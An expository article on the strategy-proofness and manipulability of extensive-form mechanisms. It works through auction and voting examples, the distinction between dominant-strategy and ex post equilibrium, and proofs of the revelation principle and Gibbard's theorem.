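# Strategy-Proofness and Manipulability of Extensive-Form Mechanisms

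## Mechanisms as one-shot reports and as game trees

In economics and game theory, a mechanism is a procedure, such as an auction or an election, that turns what people say or do into a collective outcome. The organiser needs information that only the participants have, such as what an item is worth to each bidder, and a participant may do better by misstating it. A rule for choosing outcomes is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misstating their information when everyone reports once and at the same time. But many real procedures run in stages. Bidders watch a price climb, or committee members vote one after another, and they learn something about each other along the way. Even if a rule is strategy-proof, participants may therefore gain by misstating their information when the organiser spreads the same questions over several rounds.

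### Types, outcomes and rules

The setting has a finite set of agents, a set X of outcomes, and for each agent i a set Θ_i of types. A type θ_i represents agent i's private preferences over the outcomes. When we need numerical values, we can write these preferences as a utility u_i(x, θ_i) for each outcome x. A type profile θ lists one type per agent, and θ_−i is the same list without agent i's type. A rule, often called a social choice function, is a function f that assigns an outcome f(θ) to every type profile θ.

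The utility u_i(x, θ_i) depends only on the outcome x and agent i's own type. This assumption, called private values, means that each agent knows her own preferences and that other people's types matter to her only because they change the outcome. It often fails in practice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize, gives the example of companies bidding for the right to drill for oil. Each company runs its own geological tests and would probably revise its estimate of the lease's value if it saw a rival's results. Private values rule out such revisions but allow envy and generosity, since an outcome can include what other people get and pay.

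Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, give the example of a voting rule for two voters and three candidates, L, M and R. A voter of type L ranks L first, M second and R last. A voter of type R has the reverse ranking, and a voter of type M ranks M first and is indifferent between the other two. The rule elects L if both voters are of type L, R if both are of type R, and M otherwise.

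| | Voter 2: L | Voter 2: M | Voter 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: L | L | M | M |
| Voter 1: M | M | M | M |
| Voter 1: R | M | M | R |

In the direct mechanism of a rule, all agents report a type once and simultaneously, and the organiser applies f to the reports. The rule is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is always at least as good as any other report:

u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) ≥ u_i(f(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_i)

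for every agent i, every true type θ_i, every alternative report θ′_i and every list θ_−i of reports by the others. The voting rule passes. Suppose voter 1 is of type L. If voter 2 reports L, the truth elects her favourite. If voter 2 reports M, then M wins regardless. If voter 2 reports R, the reports L and M both elect M, while R elects her least preferred candidate. Type R is the mirror image, and a type M voter can always get M by asking for it.

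### Histories, movers and information sets

An extensive-form mechanism replaces the single round of reports with a game tree. A history is the sequence of actions that agents have taken so far. Play starts from the empty history, the root of the tree. At every history that does not end the game, the tree specifies which agent moves and which actions she can take. Some definitions also let several agents move at once, or let chance move. An outcome function assigns an outcome in X to every history that ends the game.

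An agent's information sets group together the histories that she cannot tell apart when it is her turn to move. The same actions must be available at every history in a group, because otherwise she could tell the histories apart by her options. The usual definitions also assume perfect recall, meaning that no agent forgets what she once knew or did. Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, treat a mechanism as a tree together with a partition of its histories into information sets. This is convenient here because an organiser can keep the tree and change only what she lets agents see.

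The model also assumes that the tree contains the whole interaction. Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that agents in the model cannot bribe each other or damage each other's property after the mechanism ends. If they could, they would often have no dominant strategy.

In one of the trees that Wang and Zheng build for the voting rule, voter 1 moves first and reports L, M or R. Voter 2 then learns only whether that report was M, and makes her own report. The tree has a root where voter 1 moves, three histories of length one where voter 2 moves, and nine end points, one for each cell of the table above. The outcome at each end point is the winner in that cell. Voter 2 has two information sets. One contains only the history in which voter 1 reported M. The other contains the two histories in which voter 1 reported L or R, which voter 2 cannot tell apart.

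### Strategies as complete plans

A strategy names an action at every information set where the agent might have to move. In the direct mechanism, voter 2 has three strategies, one for each report she can make. In the tree, she has two information sets with three actions at each, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 strategies, such as "report R if voter 1 reported M, and L otherwise." If she learned voter 1's exact report, she would have three information sets and 27 strategies.

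*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) describes an auction with two bidders, Alice and Bob, whose values for the item are whole numbers from 1 to 10. If both report at once, Bob has ten strategies. If Alice reports first and Bob hears her number, he has ten information sets and ten possible reports at each, which makes 10¹⁰ strategies. For instance, he could plan to report 9 if Alice reports 8, and 1 otherwise. Only ten of these ten billion strategies ignore what Alice said. The item, the values and the price formula are the same in both versions, so the extra strategies come entirely from what Bob has heard.

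A complete plan specifies actions even at information sets that the agent's own earlier actions rule out, and many plans differ only at such sets. The reduced normal form merges these duplicates. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) counts two strategies of a player as one whenever they reach the same end point in every contingency.

### What it means to tell the truth in a tree

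When a mechanism asks an agent for her type, the truthful answer is clear. In a game tree she may only be able to raise a hand or stay in her seat, so the analyst has to define what those actions mean. The standard approach is to let each action stand for a set of types. For example, staying in an ascending auction at a price of 5 stands for all values above 5. At each of her moves, a truthful agent chooses the action whose set contains her type. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2021) also treats each move as a declaration about the mover's type, and keeps track of the types consistent with all her declarations so far.

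Wang and Zheng use the term gradual mechanism for a game tree in which agents report their types in stages. They picture an administrator who privately sends each active agent a form and a message. The agent ticks one of the categories of types listed on the form, and the message may include information about what other agents have ticked. Formally, an agent's available actions are non-empty, disjoint sets of types whose union is the set she chose at her previous move, or Θ_i if she has not yet moved. The game ends once f gives the same outcome for every type profile compatible with the reports.

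Under this definition, each report must refine the agent's earlier ones, so an agent who has been truthful so far always has exactly one truthful option. An agent also cannot contradict an earlier report, even if that report was a lie. For example, a bidder who has declared a value above 5 can later declare "exactly 6" or "above 6", but she cannot go back to 4.

If 4 was her real value, none of her later options contains it, so "tell the truth" no longer determines what she should do. Wang and Zheng therefore let a truth-telling strategy choose any action after a lie. Each type may then have several truth-telling strategies, but they all choose the same actions as long as the agent has been truthful. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, had earlier defined truth-telling in much the same way for what they called gradual revelation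 mechanisms, where a truthful agent chooses at each move an action that keeps her true preferences among those still possible.

Considering only gradual mechanisms is less restrictive than it may seem. Wang and Zheng note that any staged procedure that implements a rule in dominant strategies can be converted into a gradual mechanism that implements the same rule and makes truth-telling dominant. To convert it, one removes the branches that are never reached when everyone follows those strategies, then relabels each remaining action with the set of types that choose it.

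### Dominant strategies and ex post equilibrium

Write g(s_i, s_−i) for the outcome of a tree when agent i follows the strategy s_i and the others follow the strategies s_−i, and write t_i(θ_i) for the truth-telling strategy of type θ_i. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy if it is at least as good as every other strategy, whatever strategies the other agents use:

u_i(g(t_i(θ_i), s_−i), θ_i) ≥ u_i(g(s_i, s_−i), θ_i)

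for every agent i, every type θ_i, every strategy s_i and every s_−i. A tree with this property is a dominant-strategy mechanism. Where the inequality fails, some type has a profitable manipulation against some behaviour of the others.

Ex post equilibrium is a weaker standard. It requires that truth-telling be a best reply, for every type profile, when all the others are truthful too:

u_i(g(t_i(θ_i), t_−i(θ_−i)), θ_i) ≥ u_i(g(s_i, t_−i(θ_−i)), θ_i)

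for every agent i, every θ_i, every θ_−i and every s_i. The two formulas differ only in what the others may do. In the second they must follow the truth-telling plan of some type. In the first they may do anything the tree permits, including things that, as a footnote in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) puts it, are "inconsistent with any valuation function". Bob's plan to answer 8 with 9 and everything else with 1 counts under the first standard and drops out under the second.

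In a direct mechanism, truth-telling is a dominant strategy exactly when it is an ex post equilibrium, because any report another agent can submit is the truthful report of some type. In a game tree, truth-telling is still an ex post equilibrium whenever it is a dominant strategy, but Nagel and Saitto stress that the converse can fail, even with private values.

In the voting tree, honesty is dominant for voter 1 if it is optimal against all nine of voter 2's plans. Ex post equilibrium requires this only against the three plans that give the same report at both information sets. This tree happens to meet the stronger requirement. If voter 1 is of type L and reports L, the winner is L or M. If she reports M, the winner is M, and if she reports R, it is M or R. No plan of voter 2's can therefore make lying better for her than telling the truth. The same argument applies to type R with L and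 R swapped, and type M secures her favourite at once by reporting M. Voter 2 moves last, so nobody can respond to her report, and the strategy-proofness of the rule is enough to make honesty dominant for her.

### The second-price rule, sealed and on a clock

The second-price rule gives a single item to the bidder who values it most, at a price equal to the second-highest value. A fair lottery breaks ties for the highest value. A bidder's type is a number, her value for the item. Her payoff is that value minus the price if she wins and 0 if she loses.

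The sealed-bid version is the direct mechanism of this rule. Each bidder hands in one bid that the others do not see, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy here. To see why, take a bidder who values the item at 10 and let p be the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins she pays p, whatever she wrote down herself, so winning is worth 10 − p to her. Here is what she gets from a low bid, a truthful one and a high one:

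| Highest rival bid p | She bids 8 | She bids 10 | She bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. She wants to win when p is below 10 and lose when it is above 10, and a bid of 10 achieves this without her knowing p. A bid of 8 changes the result only when p is between 8 and 10, where she misses a gain, and a bid of 12 changes it only when p is between 10 and 12, where she wins at a loss. The argument also holds for ties. If p = 10, winning and losing are both worth 0. If an untruthful bid ties with p, she risks either missing a gain that a bid of 10 would have secured or taking a loss that it would have avoided. The same proof works for any value in place of 10.

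It does depend on two other things. The bidder must care only about whether she wins and at what price. Someone who enjoys seeing a rival pay more has a reason to bid above her value when she expects to lose. Her rivals must also commit to their bids without seeing hers, which is why each row of the table can hold p fixed while her own bid varies.

The clock version reaches the result in stages. In Wang and Zheng's formulation, values are whole numbers from 1 to m and the price starts at 1. At each price below m, the bidders still in the auction choose to stay or leave. If two or more stay, the price goes up by 1. If exactly one stays, she wins and pays the current price. If all of them leave at the same price, a lottery among them picks the winner, who pays that price. If the price reaches m, a lottery among the remaining bidders picks the winner, who pays m. Leaving at price p stands for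 the value p, and staying stands for all values above p, so this is a gradual mechanism. If three truthful bidders have values 4, 7 and 10, the first leaves at 4, the second leaves at 7, and the third wins and pays 7, as she would with sealed bids.

The two formats therefore carry out the same rule when values are whole numbers. The match is approximate when values can fall between two steps of the clock, and looser still in an open-outcry English auction, where bidders call out their own offers and the winner pays her last one.

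The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper describes the English auction and the sealed second-price auction as strategically equivalent. Whether that is right depends on what bidders can see. Suppose m = 10 and each bidder learns only that the auction is still going. She faces up to nine decisions to stay or leave, which gives 2⁹ = 512 complete plans, but a plan has no further effect once she has left. The reduced normal form therefore has just ten strategies, leaving at 1, at 2 and so on up to 9, or never leaving, and these correspond one to one with the ten possible sealed bids. If bidders can also see who drops out and when, a bidder can plan to leave at 6 if a certain rival leaves at 4 and otherwise to stay until 10, and no sealed bid corresponds to that plan. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bidding in Second-Price Auctions*, therefore write that ascending auctions have "a much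 more complicated strategy space". Li also calls the two formats equivalent, but adds in a footnote that this assumes clock bidders use only cut-off strategies, each fixing one price at which to quit.

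## What counts as a profitable manipulation

A profitable manipulation is a departure from truth-telling that leaves an agent better off by her own true preferences. In a direct mechanism it consists of a true type θ_i, a false report θ′_i and a list θ_−i of reports by the others such that

u_i(f(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_i) > u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i).

A rule is strategy-proof exactly when no agent has such a combination.

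Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, gives an example with three voters and four candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates, giving four points to the first, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. One voter submits the ranking x, y, z, w and another submits w, x, y, z. The third voter's true ranking is also w, x, y, z. If she submits it, x wins with ten points and w comes second with nine. If she moves x to the bottom and submits w, y, z, x, x falls to eight points and her favourite, w, wins with nine.

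Both sides of the inequality use the true type θ_i because the false report changes the outcome but not the agent's preferences. In the sealed second-price auction, the bidder who values the item at 10 loses 1 if she bids 12 against a rival's 11. Her bid is not a profitable manipulation, even though someone who valued the item at 12 would gain 1 from it.

A rule is manipulable if at least one type of agent can gain from a false report for at least one list of the other agents' reports. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, requires only a "logically possible situation" in which someone manipulates. Manipulability therefore does not depend on whether anyone will ever be in that situation and recognise it. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, point out that a successful manipulator has to know her own preferences, everyone else's,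 and how the voting procedure works.

The definition also covers only what one person can achieve alone. In the US presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. Dowding and van Hees observe that this was almost certainly not manipulation in the technical sense, since no single supporter could have changed the result by switching.

### Manipulation in a game tree

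In a tree, an agent deviates by following a different plan, and the others may respond to what she does. A profitable manipulation therefore has three parts: her true type θ_i, the strategy s_i that she follows instead of telling the truth, and the strategies s_−i that the others follow. It is profitable if

u_i(g(s_i, s_−i), θ_i) > u_i(g(t_i(θ_i), s_−i), θ_i).

The others' plans are the same on both sides of this inequality, but their actions may differ, because a plan can prescribe one action after a truthful move and another after a lie. In a direct mechanism, nobody sees anything before reporting, so a fixed plan is a fixed report and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

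Whether a manipulation exists now depends on which behaviour of the others the analyst allows.

| What the agent assumes about the others | What the absence of profitable manipulations means |
|---|---|
| Nothing: they may follow any strategies | Truth-telling is a dominant strategy |
| They tell the truth, whatever their types are | Truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium |
| They tell the truth, and their types have known probabilities | Truth-telling is a Bayesian equilibrium |

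In the last row, the agent compares expected utilities. Sequential equilibrium is a stricter version of this test for game trees. At every information set, even those nobody expects to reach, the agent must have a belief about which history has occurred and choose the best continuation given that belief. An analyst can also start from a belief that gives some probability to untruthful strategies and ask whether a lie benefits the agent on average.

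If truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium, no belief about types alone can make a lie profitable, because a lie that gains nothing in any case also gains nothing on average. The converse does not hold in general, since a lie that loses on average may still be profitable against some types.

A mechanism is called manipulable, without further qualification, if some type has a profitable manipulation against some strategies of the others. Usage varies, however. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) calls a mechanism "truthful" if truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium, so an auction can be truthful by that definition and still be manipulable.

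### Ann bids first and Ben sees her bid

Suppose Ann and Ben bid in a second-price auction where values and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and a fair lottery breaks ties. Ann values the item at 6 and bids first. Ben sees her bid before making his own. He plans to bid 9 if Ann bids 6, and 0 otherwise.

| Ann's bid | Ben's reply | Result | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Ann wins and pays 0 | 6 |
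| 6 | 9 | Ben wins and pays 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | Ann wins and pays 0 | 6 |

Bids of 5 and 7 are both profitable manipulations for Ann against this plan, because either false bid gets her the item for free, and she gets nothing if she bids truthfully. The mechanism is therefore manipulable.

Now suppose Ben bids his own value v, whatever Ann does. If v is below 6, bidding truthfully wins Ann the item at price v and earns her 6 − v. Any other bid above v earns the same, a bid equal to v earns half as much on average, and a lower bid earns nothing. If v is above 6, bidding truthfully earns her 0, and only a bid of v or more can change the result, since it may win her the item at a price above its worth to her. If v is exactly 6, every bid earns her 0. Ann therefore cannot gain by lying, and the same argument holds for any other value she might have. Ben moves last, so nobody can react to his bid,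 and bidding his value is always optimal for him. Truth-telling is thus an ex post equilibrium, even though the mechanism is manipulable.

*On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) uses a similar auction in which bidders announce their bids publicly, one after another. The first bidder values the item at 10, and the others plan to bid 9 if she bids 10 and 0 otherwise. If she bids 10, she wins at a price of 9 and gains 1. If she bids 11, she wins, pays nothing and gains 10.

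What should Ann do if she is unsure about Ben? Suppose she gives probability q to the plan that punishes a bid of 6. Otherwise she expects him to bid his value, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. Against a truthful Ben, a bid of 6 earns her 21/11 on average and a bid of 5 earns 20.5/11. The lower bid is costly only when Ben's value is exactly 5, where she enters a lottery for an item she could have won outright. Lying therefore costs her 1/22 on average if Ben is truthful and gains her 6 if he is not. It pays when

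6q > (1 − q)/22, or q > 1/133.

A suspicion of less than one per cent is enough, but the result depends on Ann knowing which bid Ben would punish. If she thinks he is equally likely to punish any of the eleven possible bids, no bid does better against his threats than 6, so she should tell the truth.

### Which lies an agent can tell

An agent who does not act truthfully can either imitate one other type throughout or behave like different types at different information sets. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre, in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms*, call the first kind of strategy consistent and the second inconsistent.

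In a gradual mechanism, where each report refines the agent's earlier ones, inconsistent strategies give her no extra opportunities against a fixed plan of the others. Each of her strategies then leads to a single end point. Her reports along the way narrow her possible types to a non-empty set. Any type in that set would have followed the same path by telling the truth, so she could have reached the same outcome by imitating that type from the beginning. Wang and Zheng can therefore test whether truth-telling is dominant by comparing values of the rule f at pairs of type profiles compatible with the same plan of the others.

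The argument breaks down when the agent has only a belief about what the others will do. Suppose Cara hears a colleague's vote before she reports, and expects yes or no with equal probability. Telling the truth gives her a payoff of 2 either way. Imitating type P gives her 3 after a yes and 0 after a no, while imitating type Q gives her 0 after a yes and 3 after a no. Either imitation averages 1.5, less than the truth gives her. But if she plans to imitate P after a yes and Q after a no, she gets 3 for certain. Checking only consistent strategies would miss this manipulation. Archbold and colleagues show that the restriction to consistent strategies is harmless for the standard they study, which counts a lie only if its best case is better than the truth's best case or its worst case is better than the truth's worst case.

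Some trees also contain actions that no truthful type would ever take, such as a veto that nobody has a reason to use. Dobzinski and colleagues show that an organiser can delete all such actions from a dominant-strategy mechanism without harming anyone's incentives. In a manipulable mechanism, deleting them may remove the manipulation, since the others then have fewer ways to react. This would not help Ann, because Ben's replies of 9 and 0 are each truthful for a bidder who values the item at that amount, even though no single type's truthful strategy combines them.

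Wang and Zheng give a truth-telling strategy freedom after a lie. This does not affect whether truth-telling is dominant or an ex post equilibrium, because a truthful agent never uses that freedom, but it allows odd plans. Suppose a bidder who values the item at 4 stays in a clock auction by mistake when the price is 4. She should leave at 5, but a plan that keeps her in until 10 still counts as truth-telling for her type.

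Andrew Mackenzie and Yu Zhou's work on menu mechanisms, which Wang and Zheng compare with their own, closes this gap. In a menu mechanism, agents pick their favourite assignment from each of a series of menus. An agent who lied about one menu can still name her true favourite on the next, so Mackenzie and Zhou can require truth-telling to be optimal even after a lie. They call this property everywhere dominance. It is useful when people make mistakes early and then want to know what to do next.

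### Ties and indifference

A manipulation has to make the agent strictly better off. If Ben bids 2 regardless, Ann earns 4 from every bid between 3 and 10, so none of her untruthful bids in that range counts as a manipulation. Truth-telling can therefore be dominant even when many lies do just as well in a given case. In such a case, the theory gives no reason to expect Ann to tell the truth rather than one of those lies.

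When candidates can tie, whether a lie is profitable can depend on how ties are broken. Suppose a voter prefers x to y and y to z, and a lie would turn a clear win for y into a tie between x and z. She gains if ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet and loses if they go to the one who comes last. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to study the manipulability of a voting scheme that allows ties without including the method of breaking them.

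If honesty gives a voter y and a lie gives her a fair lottery between x and z, her ranking of x over y over z doesn't determine whether she gains by lying. With utilities of 1 for x, 0.4 for y and 0 for z, the lie raises her expected utility from 0.4 to 0.5, but if her utility for y is 0.6, the lie lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5. Gibbard's 1977 definition therefore measures the gain by expected utility on the voter's true scale, and a scheme counts as manipulable if lying raises her expected utility on some scale that fits her ranking.

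### Should spiteful replies count?

Ben plans to bid 9 if Ann bids 6 and 0 otherwise. No value for the item makes every part of this plan optimal for him. If he values it at 2, carrying out the threat to bid 9 means paying 6 and losing 4. If he values it at 8, he is glad to win at 6, but by bidding 0 when Ann bids 5 he gives up a gain of 3. This might seem to justify disregarding such plans and calling the auction safe from manipulation.

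But Ben can also hurt Ann at no cost to himself. Suppose he values the item at 2, and plans to bid one less than Ann whenever her bid is above 2, and to bid 2 otherwise. If Ann bids 6, Ben bids 5, and she wins with a gain of 1. If she bids 3, Ben bids 2, and she gains 4, so underbidding is a profitable manipulation for her. Ben never does worse than he would by bidding his value, because he loses the auction whenever winning would cost him more than 2, and a losing bid costs nothing. His plan is a dominant strategy, so assuming he is rational does not rule it out. This plan is a better reason to worry about the auction than the threat to bid 9, because Ben needs only a slight dislike of Ann, or a wish to please the seller, to carry it out.

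Nagel and Saitto's remedy for such costless spite is to show the losing bids submitted so far but hide the highest one, as online auction houses like eBay do. A bidder who cannot profitably win then has a strict reason to bid her value. If Ben could not see Ann's bid of 6, he could not safely bid 5, because he might win and have to pay more than 2.

The main argument for counting every possible reply is that Ann then needs no assumptions about how Ben will behave. Nagel and Saitto argue that when truth-telling is dominant, an organiser can predict what people will do by assuming only that they are rational, whereas an ex post equilibrium also requires assumptions about what they expect of each other. Experiments give some reason to distrust these further assumptions. Nagel and Saitto cite a comparison of the ultimatum and dictator games as evidence that equilibrium predictions do worse than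 predictions from dominant strategies. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another can reject the proposal, in which case neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the proposed split always takes effect. Responders in the ultimatum game often reject low offers, although this costs them money, as Ben's bid of 9 may cost him.

Dowding and van Hees trace another argument, based on fairness and effort, to Mark Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis. If a voter's best choice never depends on what the others do, she does not need to collect information about them, and better-informed voters have no advantage over her. Dowding and van Hees are not persuaded, because they think the possibility of manipulation gives citizens a reason to learn about each other and about democratic procedures.

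The demanding standard, however, rules out mechanisms because of behaviour that may never occur. Dobzinski and colleagues describe the replies in their serial auction as "unreasonable" and count it as a merit of ex post equilibrium that it excludes them. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* calls the task of guarding against them "much stiffer". Rubinstein and colleagues explain that an organiser can run one procedure to choose the outcome and then another to compute the payments if the other bidders are truthful. But if they may do anything, a bidder can base his answers in the payment stage on what Ann said earlier, and the combination may no longer protect her.

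Stronger protection against manipulation can require much more communication. Dobzinski and colleagues consider the sale of m identical items to two bidders who value each additional item less than the one before, with all messages visible to both. The organiser wants the allocation with the highest total value. The communication needed grows only as a power of the number of digits in m if truth-telling has to be an ex post equilibrium, but faster than m if it has to be a dominant strategy. The gap largely closes if the organiser accepts a slightly worse allocation, for which the same paper gives a dominant-strategy mechanism with modest communication.

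A simpler solution in Ann's auction is to keep her bid secret. Ben then has to choose a single number, and bidding 6 becomes a dominant strategy for Ann. Where secrecy is impractical, there are positions between the two standards. Nagel and Saitto propose checking truth-telling against others who act only on their own private information, while still requiring an ex post equilibrium. Wang and Zheng keep the demanding standard and look for trees that are reaction-proof, meaning that no agent can harm another's incentive to be truthful by reacting to newly learned information.

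### Honesty is not part of the tree

All these definitions compare a deviation with truth-telling, but a bare tree does not determine which strategy is truthful. Gibbard made this point in 1973 using game forms, which are games without utilities attached to their outcomes. A game form specifies what each player can do and what results, but a player's strategies need not be statements about her preferences. Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on Gibbard's paper, that manipulability is therefore a property of a game form together with a function σ_k for each player k, which assigns to each preference ordering the strategy that honestly represents it. The truth-telling strategies t_i(θ_i) play the same role for trees.

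Whether a mechanism counts as manipulable can depend on which function defines honest behavior. In a sealed first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If an honest bid equals the bidder's value, a bidder who values the item at 10 earns 0 by bidding honestly, but she can earn 3 by bidding 7 when her rival bids 6. Suppose instead that an honest bid is half the bidder's value. If there are two bidders who care only about their expected gain, and their values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, honest bidding is a Bayesian equilibrium. It is still not dominant, because a bidder who values the item at 10 would rather bid 3 than 5 if she knew that her rival had bid 2.

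The function that defines a player's honest strategy may depend only on that player's own preferences. Dowding and van Hees argue that a Nader supporter's vote for Gore can be sincere, since she supports the candidate she likes best among those who can win. The vote would still be a manipulation if it decided the result, because "vote for your favourite among those who can win" requires information about the other voters and so cannot define an honest strategy.

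An analyst can avoid choosing a function that assigns each type its honest strategy by asking whether every type has a dominant strategy. If every type has one, the analyst can declare it to be the honest strategy, and nobody has a profitable manipulation. If some type has none, whichever strategy the analyst declares honest for that type, another does strictly better against some behaviour of the others. Gibbard's impossibility theorem shows that only trivial game forms pass this test when players can have any preferences.

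Ann's auction fails it even though her preferences are very simple. Whatever she bids, Ben could have planned to reply with 9 to that bid and 0 to any other, so a different bid would have got her the item for nothing. When she values the item at 6, none of her eleven bids is dominant, and relabelling them cannot make the auction immune to manipulation.

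## What no game tree can achieve: the revelation principle for dominant strategies

Letting Ben see Ann's bid before he bids can spoil a second-price auction that works well with sealed bids. But asking questions in sequence cannot make honesty dominant under a rule that people would manipulate if they all reported at once. This follows from the revelation principle for dominant strategies. If a game tree gives every type of every agent a dominant strategy, the rule it carries out is strategy-proof, so honesty is already dominant in the rule's direct mechanism.

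### The proof

Take any tree, with any number of rounds, any information sets and any actions. Suppose that every type θ_i of every agent i has a dominant strategy, and write d_i(θ_i) for it. If a type has several, pick one. Let f record the outcome that these strategies produce for each type profile:

f(θ) = g(d_1(θ_1), …, d_n(θ_n)).

Now suppose that an agent i could profit by lying in the direct mechanism of f. Then there are a true type θ_i, a false report θ′_i and reports θ_−i by the others such that

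u_i(f(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_i) > u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i).

Replacing f by its definition on both sides gives

u_i(g(d_i(θ′_i), d_−i(θ_−i)), θ_i) > u_i(g(d_i(θ_i), d_−i(θ_−i)), θ_i).

This second inequality means that, in the game tree, an agent of type θ_i does better with the plan meant for type θ′_i than with her own when the others follow d_−i(θ_−i). But her own plan is dominant, so no other plan can do better. Therefore no profitable lie exists, and f is strategy-proof.

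One can think of the direct mechanism as a proxy service in which the agent tells the organiser her type and the organiser plays the tree for her, using the best plan for that type. If she lies, the organiser uses the best plan for a different type, which she could have played herself in the tree.

The argument goes back to Gibbard's 1973 paper. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, state it as a general theorem and warn that honesty, though dominant in the new direct mechanism, need not be the only dominant strategy. In their example, each of two players has three strategies and two possible preference orderings. The direct mechanism keeps only two strategies per player, one for each ordering. For some types, the other player's deleted strategy was the only one against which lying did strictly worse than honesty. Without it, lying is also dominant,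 and if both players lie they get an inefficient outcome that the original mechanism would never have produced for their types. This can happen only when players are indifferent between some outcomes, because two dominant strategies of the same type always lead to equally good outcomes, and for someone with a strict ranking, equally good outcomes are the same outcome.

### Ex post equilibrium is enough

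The proof compares agent i's plans only when the others follow d_−i(θ_−i), the plans of some list of types. It never uses the fact that her plan is also optimal against other behaviour, such as Ben's threat to bid 9 if Ann bids 6. The same two inequalities therefore show that f is strategy-proof even if the plans d_i(θ_i) form only an ex post equilibrium of the tree.

A weak property of the tree can imply a strong property of the rule. This is because the other agents can only submit types in a direct mechanism, so the two standards coincide there. The argument relies on private values, which mean that agent i does not care whether the submitted types are true.

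Without private values, honesty can be an ex post equilibrium without being a dominant strategy, even in a direct mechanism. Suppose two companies each test a plot of land for oil, and the lease is worth the sum of their two test results to whichever company gets it. The company that reports the higher result wins and pays twice the other's report. If both are honest, a company with a result of 5 facing a rival with a result of 1 pays 2 for a lease worth 6. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium because, if its rival is honest, a company gains from winning exactly when its own result is higher. But suppose the rival found 1 and reports 4. An honest report of 5 then wins the lease at a price of 8, for a loss of 2. The company would have done better to report 3 and lose, so honesty is not dominant.

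Uncertainty about one's own preferences is less of an obstacle. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (2014) applies the same substitution to players who know only a set of values that contains their true one. A mechanism with an ex post equilibrium can again be turned into a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

### What staging cannot repair

The principle implies that if a rule is manipulable in its direct mechanism, no game tree for that rule can make honesty dominant, or even an ex post equilibrium. Gibbard's points vote is such a rule, because a voter with the ranking w, x, y, z can get w elected instead of x by submitting w, y, z, x. A committee cannot prevent this by staging the vote, whether it asks for last choices first, keeps early answers secret, or publishes running totals. If the staged vote elects the rule's winner whenever everyone follows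 the honest plan, this voter can act throughout as an honest voter with the ranking w, y, z, x would. When the others follow their own honest plans, w still wins instead of x.

She needs no information about the others to carry out this imitation, so hiding their answers cannot prevent it. Hiding them may, however, keep her from knowing when lying would benefit her.

To get honest behaviour, the organiser must change the rule or accept a weaker standard, such as subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires optimal play even after deviations. Under that standard, later moves in some game trees can deter lies.

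### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard showed that very few rules are strategy-proof when no preferences are ruled out. Suppose that a game form has at least three possible outcomes, that chance plays no role, and that every player has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences are. Then one player is a dictator, meaning that for each possible outcome x she has a strategy that produces x no matter what the others do.

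By the revelation principle, it is enough to study the direct mechanism. For two voters with strict rankings, the argument is short:

1. If both voters rank a first, a wins. Some pair of rankings produces a, since a is a possible outcome. Change voter 1's ranking to one with a on top. Outcome a must still win, or a voter with the new ranking would submit the old one. Then do the same for voter 2.
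2. Fix voter 1's report, with a on top, and let O be the set of outcomes that voter 2 can still bring about. Voter 2 must always get her favourite outcome in O, or she would lie. By step 1, O contains a.
3. O depends only on voter 1's top choice. Suppose two reports both put a first, but b is in O only after the first report. If voter 2 ranks b first and a second, the first report leads to b and the second to a. A voter 1 whose true ranking is the first would then submit the second.
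4. O contains either a alone or every possible outcome. Suppose it contains b but not c. By step 3, we can let voter 1 rank a first, c second and b third. If voter 2 ranks c first and b second, b wins. But voter 1 could have put c on top, and c would have won by step 1.
5. The answer in step 4 is the same for every top choice. Suppose O contains only a when voter 1 puts a first, but everything when she puts b first. If her true ranking is b, a, c and voter 2 ranks c first, c wins. She would rather put a first and get a.

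So either voter 2 can never change the result, which makes voter 1 a dictator, or voter 2 always gets her favourite, which makes her the dictator. Gibbard's theorem extends this conclusion to any number of players.

The dictator of the direct mechanism is also a dictator in the original game form. Suppose her plan for a ranking with x on top led to a different outcome y against some strategy of the other player. If he ranked y first, that strategy would do better against her plan than his dominant strategy, which leads to x, and this contradicts dominance.

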